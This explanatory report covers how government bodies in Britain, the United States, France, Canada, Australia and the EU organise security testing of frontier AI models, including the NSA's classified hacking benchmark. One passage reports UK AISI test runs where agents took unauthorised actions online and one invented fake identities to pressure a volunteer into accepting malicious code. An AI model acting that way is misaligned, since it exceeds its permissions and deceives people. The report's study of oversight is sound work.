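UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until 22 July 2026. That day Burnham, the new Prime Minister, broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). On 30 November, the institute's website still listed the old department.

The Cabinet Office has long housed the officials who coordinate national security policy and prepare joint intelligence assessments for ministers. The institute has therefore moved closer to people who use GCHQ's reports, although GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary. The institute has also moved closer to the Prime Minister. In September its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became its vice-chair and also security adviser to a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet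 Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The move gave the institute no new legal powers, and it still relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in November in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That goodwill can depend on another government. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute confirmed that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1.

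By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited the resumption to weeks of talks with the US government and the companies. GCHQ's long partnership with the NSA had not prevented the interruption. The NCSC could not have made up for a longer interruption, because its warnings about new models depend on someone in Britain being able to test them.

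Britain still had no general AI law in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. At the end of November the government was still promising to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Ministers have talked of adding reports of AI incidents and near misses to the bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said in October that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers" and that any duty to report might fall only on the organisations that an AI agent had harmed, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

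## How do US civilian and security agencies test AI models together?

Like its British counterpart, CAISI relies on other agencies for the secret knowledge that some of its tests require. In the United States, that knowledge is spread across several departments. The NSA tracks foreign hackers, the Energy Department's laboratories hold the country's expertise on nuclear weapons, and the Department of Homeland Security assesses chemical and biological threats. CAISI works with these departments mainly through the TRAINS Taskforce.

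### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024. The first members came from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and from the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. The Defense Department contributed the NSA and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI. The ten Energy Department laboratories include Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three that work on nuclear weapons.

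The taskforce covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological dangers, hacking, threats to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reports that members help test models in the areas they know best. The CIA and the FBI were not among the founding members. NIST said in May 2026 that participants came from more than ten agencies but did not name the new ones, so outsiders cannot tell whether either has joined.

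CAISI chairs the taskforce, but the founding announcement mentions no power to make members run tests or share findings. Members choose what to contribute. When the taskforce began, Defense One reported doubts about the institute's future because the incoming president, Donald Trump, wanted to repeal the Biden order under which it had been set up. Trump repealed the order, but his administration kept the taskforce and the institute, which it renamed.

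### Who tested what under National Security Memorandum 25

The taskforce helped carry out National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, but it remains a detailed public account of how the agencies were meant to divide the work. It assigned tests mainly by whether they were classified. The US AI Safety Institute would lead unclassified tests, and agencies with secret knowledge of a subject would run classified ones.

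| Danger | Who led unclassified tests | Who was to develop classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI Safety Institute | NSA AI Security Center |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Energy Department, working with the institute and the NSA |
| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | Energy Department (pilot facility), with threat information from Homeland Security |
| Models acting by themselves in harmful ways | AI Safety Institute | Nobody named |

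Unlike with other risks, the Energy Department led even the unclassified tests for nuclear risk. The department's tests could use restricted data, the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and materials.

The plans for chemical and biological tests were less advanced. The memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, but for chemical and biological threats it asked only for a roadmap within 210 days and a pilot project within 270. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. This is difficult because the most direct way to check a model's instructions for making a nerve agent is to follow them.

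The memorandum also kept the institute out of decisions about the government's own use of AI. An agency that wanted a model for national security work had to evaluate it for that purpose itself. The institute therefore assessed only whether a model was dangerous in the wrong hands, while the NSA could also assess whether it would be useful to the agency.

All the testing deadlines fell after Trump took office in January 2025. He left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months.

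### The agreements with developers

None of this gave the government a right to obtain a model. The institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

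By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unavailable to the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If 40 evaluations took place after the first agreements, that would be about two a month. Memorandum 25 had asked for tests of at least two models in the first 180 days. NIST did not say how many separate models CAISI evaluated or how many of the evaluations involved a security agency, so the total is weak evidence of joint testing.

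The announcement confirmed that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. It also said that evaluators from across government may take part in tests. It did not say how those evaluators may use what they learn, which matters if their agency also collects intelligence.

NIST says the new agreements "support" testing in classified environments, which are computer systems and rooms approved for secret material. This wording means only that such tests are possible, but Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested" there.

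Running a model on approved government computers in a classified environment lets testers use secret questions without giving them to the company, as they would if the model ran on the company's servers. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI also began working in March with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods could in principle let an agency score a model on secret questions without showing them to the developer, and without the developer handing over the model.

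The announcement was online for less than a week. By the afternoon of Monday 11 May, its link led to an error message and later to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished Executive Order 14409, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, whose report appears in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By June, officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Journal did not report that anyone had cancelled the agreements, and it said CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies.

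### A joint test from start to finish

Suppose a developer is a few months from releasing a model, and the government wants to know whether the model could help someone break into networks or build a nuclear weapon. Memorandum 25 and the 2026 agreements describe the roles in such a test, but neither describes an actual test.

The developer gives CAISI, the industry's main point of contact in the government, access to the model, probably in a version that refuses fewer requests than the public one will. The Energy Department also needs the model for the nuclear test. Memorandum 25 directed the department to set up the technical and legal means to move companies' models quickly and securely to its own facilities.

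CAISI can start the unclassified hacking tests with its own staff, and specialists from other agencies may join in. If the NSA wants to know whether the model can use a technique it knows only from classified sources, it runs that test itself, and CAISI need not learn what the technique is.

The Energy Department runs the nuclear test and supplies the classified knowledge it requires. Its specialists know which answers would help a bomb-maker and which only sound plausible. Under the memorandum, they were to build automated tests and a system for people to question the model by hand. They also had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training on chosen material). A model that knows little about weapons as supplied may do much better after a skilled user trains it further.

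Memorandum 25 required every agency that tested AI systems to send its results to the institute within 30 days of finishing, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute passed its own findings and suggested fixes to the developer, the president's national security adviser and, where appropriate, other agencies. If any agency found that a model could be used to significantly harm public safety, the institute was the main channel for telling the developer. The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year on the test findings and whether the fixes had worked.

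The Energy Department had 30 days to complete its first evaluation once its nuclear security arm had the model at the right level of classification, and another 30 days to send the institute the results. If it used all that time, the institute would get the results two months after the model arrived, and a developer in a hurry might already have released the model.

A harder problem was that the institute had to deliver findings its staff might not have been allowed to read. If the model answered a secret question correctly, the Energy Department could not reveal the question without disclosing the information it was trying to protect. The developer might learn that its model posed a nuclear risk without learning which answers to block. Regular contact through the TRAINS Taskforce could help, because members who know one another's work can agree before a test on what they can tell the company.

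### The NSA AI Security Center

The NSA's own unit is older than the taskforce. General Paul Nakasone, then NSA director, announced it on 28 September 2023, according to the Associated Press' *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). He put it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the NSA works with companies and foreign partners to protect the American defence industry from mainly Chinese and Russian attackers.

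The center's main job is to protect AI systems, especially those used by defence contractors and in the government's national security systems. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page defines this as keeping them from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". An attacker might tamper with a model's training data, trick the finished model into a harmful action, or get it to disclose secrets. The page also describes the center's work with industry as "Intel-Driven", so what the NSA learns about foreign attackers is supposed to shape the advice companies receive.

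The center's first guidance, published in April 2024, was for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else (NSA, 2024). CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand were partners. Guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems followed in May 2025 (NSA, 2025). In December 2025 the NSA joined CISA, Australia's cyber agency and others in advising on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. In April 2024 the center had also listed model testing and incident response as future topics. Incident response became the subject of the joint practices with CAISI and CISA in October 2026.

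CAISI mostly studies how people could misuse a model, whereas the center began by studying how they could attack one. Their work overlaps, since the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 were of the kind the center studies, and Memorandum 25 required the center to measure how far a misused model could speed up hacking. They differ more clearly in whom they serve. CAISI serves developers and, until the summer of 2026, published much of its work. The center serves the people who defend military and intelligence systems, and its tests are classified.

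The NSA does not need CAISI to obtain a model. In May 2026, American media reported that the agency had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos and was running tests with it, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). The report did not make clear whether the NSA was assessing how dangerous Mythos was or how useful it would be for the agency's own work.

### What replaced the 2024 memorandum

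Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, rescinding Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The new memorandum's 15 addressees include the directors of the CIA and the FBI but not the Commerce Secretary, and the text does not mention CAISI.

The new memorandum is mostly about helping the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI quickly and safely. It also gives the NSA's center a larger role with industry. Within 120 days, the center and several departments had to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. These may include sharing intelligence about threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff and better security for data centers. One stated aim is to stop malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a better model's answers.

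The memorandum also required the NSA Director and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, to be published where appropriate. It does not repeat the rule that agencies send their results to the civilian institute within 30 days, or name one channel for telling a developer about a dangerous finding. Agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". A developer could therefore have CAISI testing its model and the NSA testing its defences, with no published rule on how the two share findings.

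The classified annex that the memorandum called for within 90 days may settle some of this. Agencies can also keep sharing results through TRAINS without a presidential instruction, though they no longer have a publicly stated duty to do so.

### Ten million dollars a year

If CAISI spent its whole $10 million budget on two evaluations a month, it would have about $415,000 for each. But the budget also has to cover chairing the taskforce, developing standards for AI agents, serving as the industry's main contact in the government, and helping the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, evaluate AI systems. UK AISI has about eight times as much money, although most leading developers are American.

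Joint testing partly makes up for CAISI's limited in-house expertise. CAISI does not have to build a nuclear weapons laboratory or employ career specialists in Russian hacking, because other members of TRAINS already have them. But a small institute that relies on other agencies for most of its classified expertise is poorly placed to check their work. If the NSA reported, based on a classified test, that a model was or was not dangerous, CAISI would need cleared staff, suitable computers and time to form its own view.

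OpenAI called in June 2026 for CAISI to have more money and responsibility, and the Wall Street Journal reported that companies including OpenAI had urged administration officials to preserve its power. The companies have an interest in this because they know CAISI, and some analysts expect national security officials to be more willing than CAISI to delay a model's release.

Leadership turnover at CAISI has made the job harder. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. By then its officials were being asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated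 Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

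## What changed when the NSA was put in charge of a classified benchmark in 2026?

At the start of May 2026, CAISI was the US government's main hub for testing AI models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. By the end of the month, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that draft plans appeared to favour the spy agencies.

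In May, President Trump came within hours of signing an order that would have given the government 90 days with a new model. He rejected it and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

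### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House order gave three officials 60 days to set up a testing system. They were the Treasury Secretary, the NSA Director (acting for the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Defense Secretary) and the Director of CISA (acting for the Homeland Security Secretary).

Clause (a) directs them to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They must share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the clause does not specify who judges what is appropriate. It then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director, who must consult a shorter list of officials.

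| Official | Role in designing the benchmark and framework | Role in the determination |
|---|---|---|
| NSA Director | Joint lead | Decides |
| CISA Director | Joint lead | Consulted |
| Treasury Secretary | Joint lead | Not named |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science and technology adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce Secretary, through the NIST Director | Consulted | Not named |

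NIST therefore has a say in the benchmark's design but no named role in applying it. The design list also includes "other agencies, as appropriate", while the list for the determination adds only other representatives of the Department of War. The NSA Director may ask CAISI for advice, but the order does not require it.

The wording leaves unclear who decides whether a particular model qualifies. Read strictly, "such a determination" refers to setting the threshold, and a later clause has developers ask "the Federal Government", not the NSA, whether their model qualifies. Most commentators assume that the NSA Director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The difference would matter if, say, CISA and the NSA disagreed about a model.

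Under clause (b), the three officials must design a voluntary framework with developers. Developers can then ask whether a model they are building counts as covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners, though news reports often describe this as 30 days before publication. A developer that wanted to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October could give it to the government on 1 September, and release it to the public whenever it liked. Anthropic had already done something similar with Mythos Preview, which it shared with about 150 organisations working on cyber defence.

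Thirty days is probably long enough for automated hacking tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest practice network took less than a day. But thirty days is a short time to find out what a skilled attacker could get from a model with extra training and better tools.

The order promises developers protections under six headings: confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with access steals or leaks the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. "Use" matters most to a company lending a model to an agency that also spies, since it would cover what the agency may do with the model besides testing it. The order leaves the terms to the framework.

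Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. The clause limits only section 3, and the administration has used other powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for Congress, mentions that officials had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which a company deciding whether to volunteer would have known.

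Developers also have no way to contest the label. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, pointed out on the day of signing that companies can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". The label carries no penalty. Another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, so officials also regard these models as useful for defence.

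Section 2 of the order set up a separate channel for sharing, directing the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. CAISI has no named role in it either. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in 2027.

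The benchmark covers only hacking. Memorandum 25 had also assigned tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, and Trump rescinded that memorandum three days after signing the order.

### The memorandum of 5 June

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), replaced it. The Wall Street Journal reported that a section of the memorandum on AI threats named security officials and left out CAISI. The text never mentions CAISI or NIST and supports the substance of the Journal's report, although the provisions on threats are spread over several clauses.

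The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The State Department must work out how to share the findings with allies. The Director, the Secretary of War and the NSA Director must also write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, in coordination with the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury. The other provisions on threats cover the partnerships to protect companies' models, which the NSA's AI Security Center helps run, and the standard testing methods.

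The omission does not forbid anyone from working with CAISI. The memorandum defines the "national security enterprise" to include agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role", which could describe CAISI. The memorandum's main subject is the government's own use of AI, over which the institute had little say before. But the new text does not give anyone the institute's old jobs of leading unclassified tests and warning developers.

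The memorandum also directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". So within four days the NSA had gained a central role in judging which new models were dangerous and a presidential instruction to obtain the best ones quickly.

### CAISI stops publishing

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Journal's report, which Hindustan Times carried, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who both wanted security to count for more when the government evaluates models. A White House spokeswoman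 said the whole administration was working closely together.

Some of the objections came from the president's own party. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and supported its work with CAISI, but asked the White House to let CAISI go on testing and, as far as possible, publishing. He pointed to CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, the latest from 1 May, which described security flaws in the company's models and compared them with American ones.

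DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and CAISI had tested them without a classified benchmark, so another report on them would have revealed nothing about the NSA's tasks or threshold. The White House could reasonably have wanted a short pause in publication to keep two parts of government from giving different verdicts while the new system was being designed. But CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, three months after the White House said the framework was complete.

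### An unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had met its deadline. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Observers had expected to read the final version because the order classified only the benchmark and its threshold. An official replied that the government does not broadcast everything that is unclassified.

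Officials presented the framework to companies at a meeting the next day but did not let them scan or photograph it. Five weeks later, the companies were "essentially relying on memory", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026). By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and the framework clearly defines neither phrase. The order instead uses a threshold of hacking ability. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies, "you know what I mean".

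According to the people briefed, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log who did. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that a government collection of sensitive details about models would itself attract attackers, and these rules respond to that danger. None of the reports describes the limits on use. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would take part in each review, which may spread the work more widely than the order's text suggests.

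Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. Testers would then see nearly the same model the public would get, but the developer would have little time to change it if the testers found a serious problem.

Firms that were not at the meeting knew much less. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller companies objected, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that firms would not volunteer for a review whose terms they had not seen. America's allies were also uncertain, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nobody had said publicly whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although the Hugging Face attack had happened only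 weeks before.

### Open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. On the day companies learned this, Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026).

The exclusion has a practical reason as well as a commercial one. The trusted-partner system depends on the developer controlling who can use the model, and the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Chinese developers would probably not submit their models anyway. The NSA, like anyone else, can download an open-weight model and test it.

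But by then the open-weight model is out, and nobody can recall it. For a closed model, a test after release can still lead the company to add safeguards or withdraw access. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models, but the framework doesn't provide it. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had also stopped, so the government had no regular way to tell the public how dangerous such models were.

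On the same day in August, UK AISI published details of its own failures. Agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no harm.

### "Access to all the models"

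On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operating.

"Access" could mean that the NSA uses a model through the company's own service, runs a copy on government computers, or uses one to test the security of classified networks. A customer might want any of these, and none requires the 30-day review.

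The NSA was already using Anthropic's models. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, current and former officials said the agency was trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

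The NSA could have good reasons for wanting a model for both testing and spying, and trying to use one in real operations is a good way to learn how dangerous it is. But a developer cannot tell from the public record whether the NSA would keep a copy lent for testing separate from copies used for spying.

### The Super Intelligence Force and CAISI's new reporting line

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate federal AI policy. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

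The White House has published little about the Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarises its reported charter, which covers threats to infrastructure, finance, farming and the water supply. Under the charter, the Force would also examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would be a large change from the voluntary arrangements of the summer. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, so if the period began on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

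Having an intelligence chief lead AI policy does not make it an intelligence operation. Most of the charter's subjects are civilian, and Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk. But nobody from the Commerce Department appears among the leaders and members named in these reports. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force, which will work with Clayton to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

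CAISI could still publish advice, such as the joint guidance of 16 October on AI incidents, which the NSA announced four days later. Unlike the assessments CAISI used to publish, the guidance contains no performance results for particular models.

The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had an informal reporting line to the White House, but did not name the office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

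### How much of this needs to be secret?

Defenders of the new system argue, with good reason, that the NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency. An NSA specialist can judge whether a model has found something new or only repeated a known technique. CAISI could draw on the same specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce, but the NSA Director can assign them to the work.

Cairncross said in August that any regulation of AI "would be obsolete 48 hours" after it had gone through the process, and that government and companies needed a flexible way to exchange information. This is more an argument against regulation than for putting the NSA in charge. CAISI already had voluntary agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, whereas in late August there was still no public evidence that the new programme had tested anything.

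The argument for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. A detailed set of hacking tests could help attackers measure and improve their own tools, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledged. Published tasks can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers.

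The case for secrecy is weaker for the results. UK AISI publishes scores, costs and the general design of its practice networks without giving away a method of attack. There may be some reason to hide the threshold, since a developer that knew it could adjust a model to score just below it. None of these reasons applies to the framework, which covers matters such as how a company contacts the government and who may open its files.

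The administration does publish some findings, such as the December statement that AI discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. AI companies had come forward and taken part in that assessment, which is how Cairncross said the system should work. But the statement did not name the affected cryptographic systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026), so independent experts could not check the reassurance.

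### Who checks the NSA?

Mingyan Liu made the main objection in October, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objected that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without outside validation of either step. Liu proposed using outside assessors and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

Suppose the benchmark has 50 tasks and a model that solves 30 counts as covered. The scoring software has an unnoticed fault that makes it reject correct solutions to some tasks. A model solves 34 tasks, but the software rejects six of its solutions, so the model scores 28 and the NSA concludes that it is not covered. The developer may learn only that conclusion and has no reason to complain. Companies and outside researchers cannot find the fault because they cannot see the tasks.

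Mistakes are common in testing. A misconfigured router in UK AISI's Zero Energy network gave models an easier route in, but the institute disclosed this, so readers could account for it when interpreting the results. The NSA's staff may be just as careful, but because their benchmark is classified, only people with the right clearance can point out errors they miss.

Liu slightly overstates the problem in claiming that no party has the expertise to catch errors. The NSA Director must consult CISA, which knows a great deal about defending networks, and developers run their own hacking tests. Consulted officials can object, though they would mostly rely on the NSA's own results.

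The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. A developer whose model the NSA wrongly labels as covered loses at most 30 days, and only if it agrees to take part, but if the NSA wrongly leaves a dangerous model off the list, the developer may release it with no further government review. CAISI, which was still testing models internally in June, might notice the mistake, but the order does not require the NSA to show it the result.

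## How do other countries arrange it, and what passes between countries?

Britain and the United States set up civilian testing bodies and linked them to agencies that hold classified information. France went further and gave its defence and security secretariat a role in running its institute from the start. Canada and Australia put their institutes in industry ministries and treat the security agencies as outside partners. The European Union has a regulator with more power over developers than any of these institutes, but it has no intelligence service like the NSA or GCHQ.

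| Institute | Who is in charge | Place of the security agencies | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (INESIA) | The economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat | The cyber agency ANSSI is one of four members | A work programme and advice on testing |
| Canada | The innovation ministry | Outside the leadership | Guidance and blog posts on evaluation |
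| Australia | The industry department | Outside partners | Reports on joint tests with other countries |

### France

France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. Its mission was to bring together bodies already working in the field, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). LNE (2025), the national measurement laboratory, lists itself as a member alongside ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a government unit that studies online platforms.

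LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* confirms that the enterprise directorate and the defence and security secretariat steer the institute. ANSSI is part of the secretariat, according to an Assemblée nationale record, so the secretariat helps to steer the institute and also oversees one of its members. The secretariat also prepares the defence councils, where the president and senior ministers settle policy on nuclear deterrence and intelligence. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* reported that President Macron devoted a whole council to AI in October 2026.

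INESIA is therefore close to the centre of French security policy, but it may not have access to intercepted messages. Britain's NCSC, which defends networks, is part of the agency that intercepts foreign communications. France gives the two jobs to separate agencies. ANSSI defends networks, while the DGSE, the foreign intelligence service, is not a member of INESIA. ANSSI learns a good deal about attackers by helping their victims, but INESIA would need another route to the DGSE's secrets, and the obvious one is the secretariat.

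LeMagIT describes eleven projects for 2026 and 2027. ANSSI leads one called SEPIA, and the defence ministry's AI agency contributes to it. SEPIA catalogues known attacks on AI products and develops security tests that outside auditors will run. Several other projects support regulation, including one to give testing tools to the 16 or more French regulators that apply the EU's AI Act.

LeMagIT also noted that outsiders generally had to rely on what developers said about their own models' hacking, nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. INESIA wants to change this, but a year after its launch, ANSSI's membership had not yet led to a French testing programme like UK AISI's.

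### Canada

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has the same initials as the American CAISI. According to its *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page, Canada's innovation ministry leads the institute and draws on the National Research Council, a government research body. CIFAR, a research organisation, funds outside experts.

Canada's equivalent of GCHQ is the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which describes itself as responsible for foreign signals intelligence, cyber security and foreign cyber operations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of CSE, much as the NCSC is part of GCHQ.

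The Canadian government obtained Anthropic's Mythos through the Cyber Centre in June 2026. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said the government had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations search their systems for flaws, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). The choice made sense because protecting government systems is the Cyber Centre's job. It also meant the officials best placed to learn what Mythos could do worked for a signals intelligence agency rather than the institute set up to study advanced models.

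The institute has since gained a reason to work more closely with CSE. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon announced $2 million for the institute's research on cyber defence, including AI-enabled attacks and earlier detection of threats. Days earlier the government had disclosed an attack on an online export control system that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Researchers who want to study real attacks need records of them, and Canadian organisations report incidents to CSE's Cyber Centre.

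Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports that Canada's AI strategy also promises faster testing and deployment of AI with security and intelligence agencies. This promise concerns the agencies' own use of AI and doesn't require them to share any information about threats with the institute.

### Australia

Australia's AI Safety Institute lists the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) as a technical partner and says it also engages with the National Intelligence Community, a group of agencies that includes the ASD. Neither has a stated role in running the institute. The institute also has agreements with frontier developers and takes part in joint tests with other countries. These tests have covered how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud.

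Despite the partnership, the institute heard about the Medicare portal four days after the ASD did. But the institute was very new. In May 2026, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described it as "currently being established". It may take time for formal partners to start contacting each other routinely.

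### The European Union

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 55, developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding access to a model and fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

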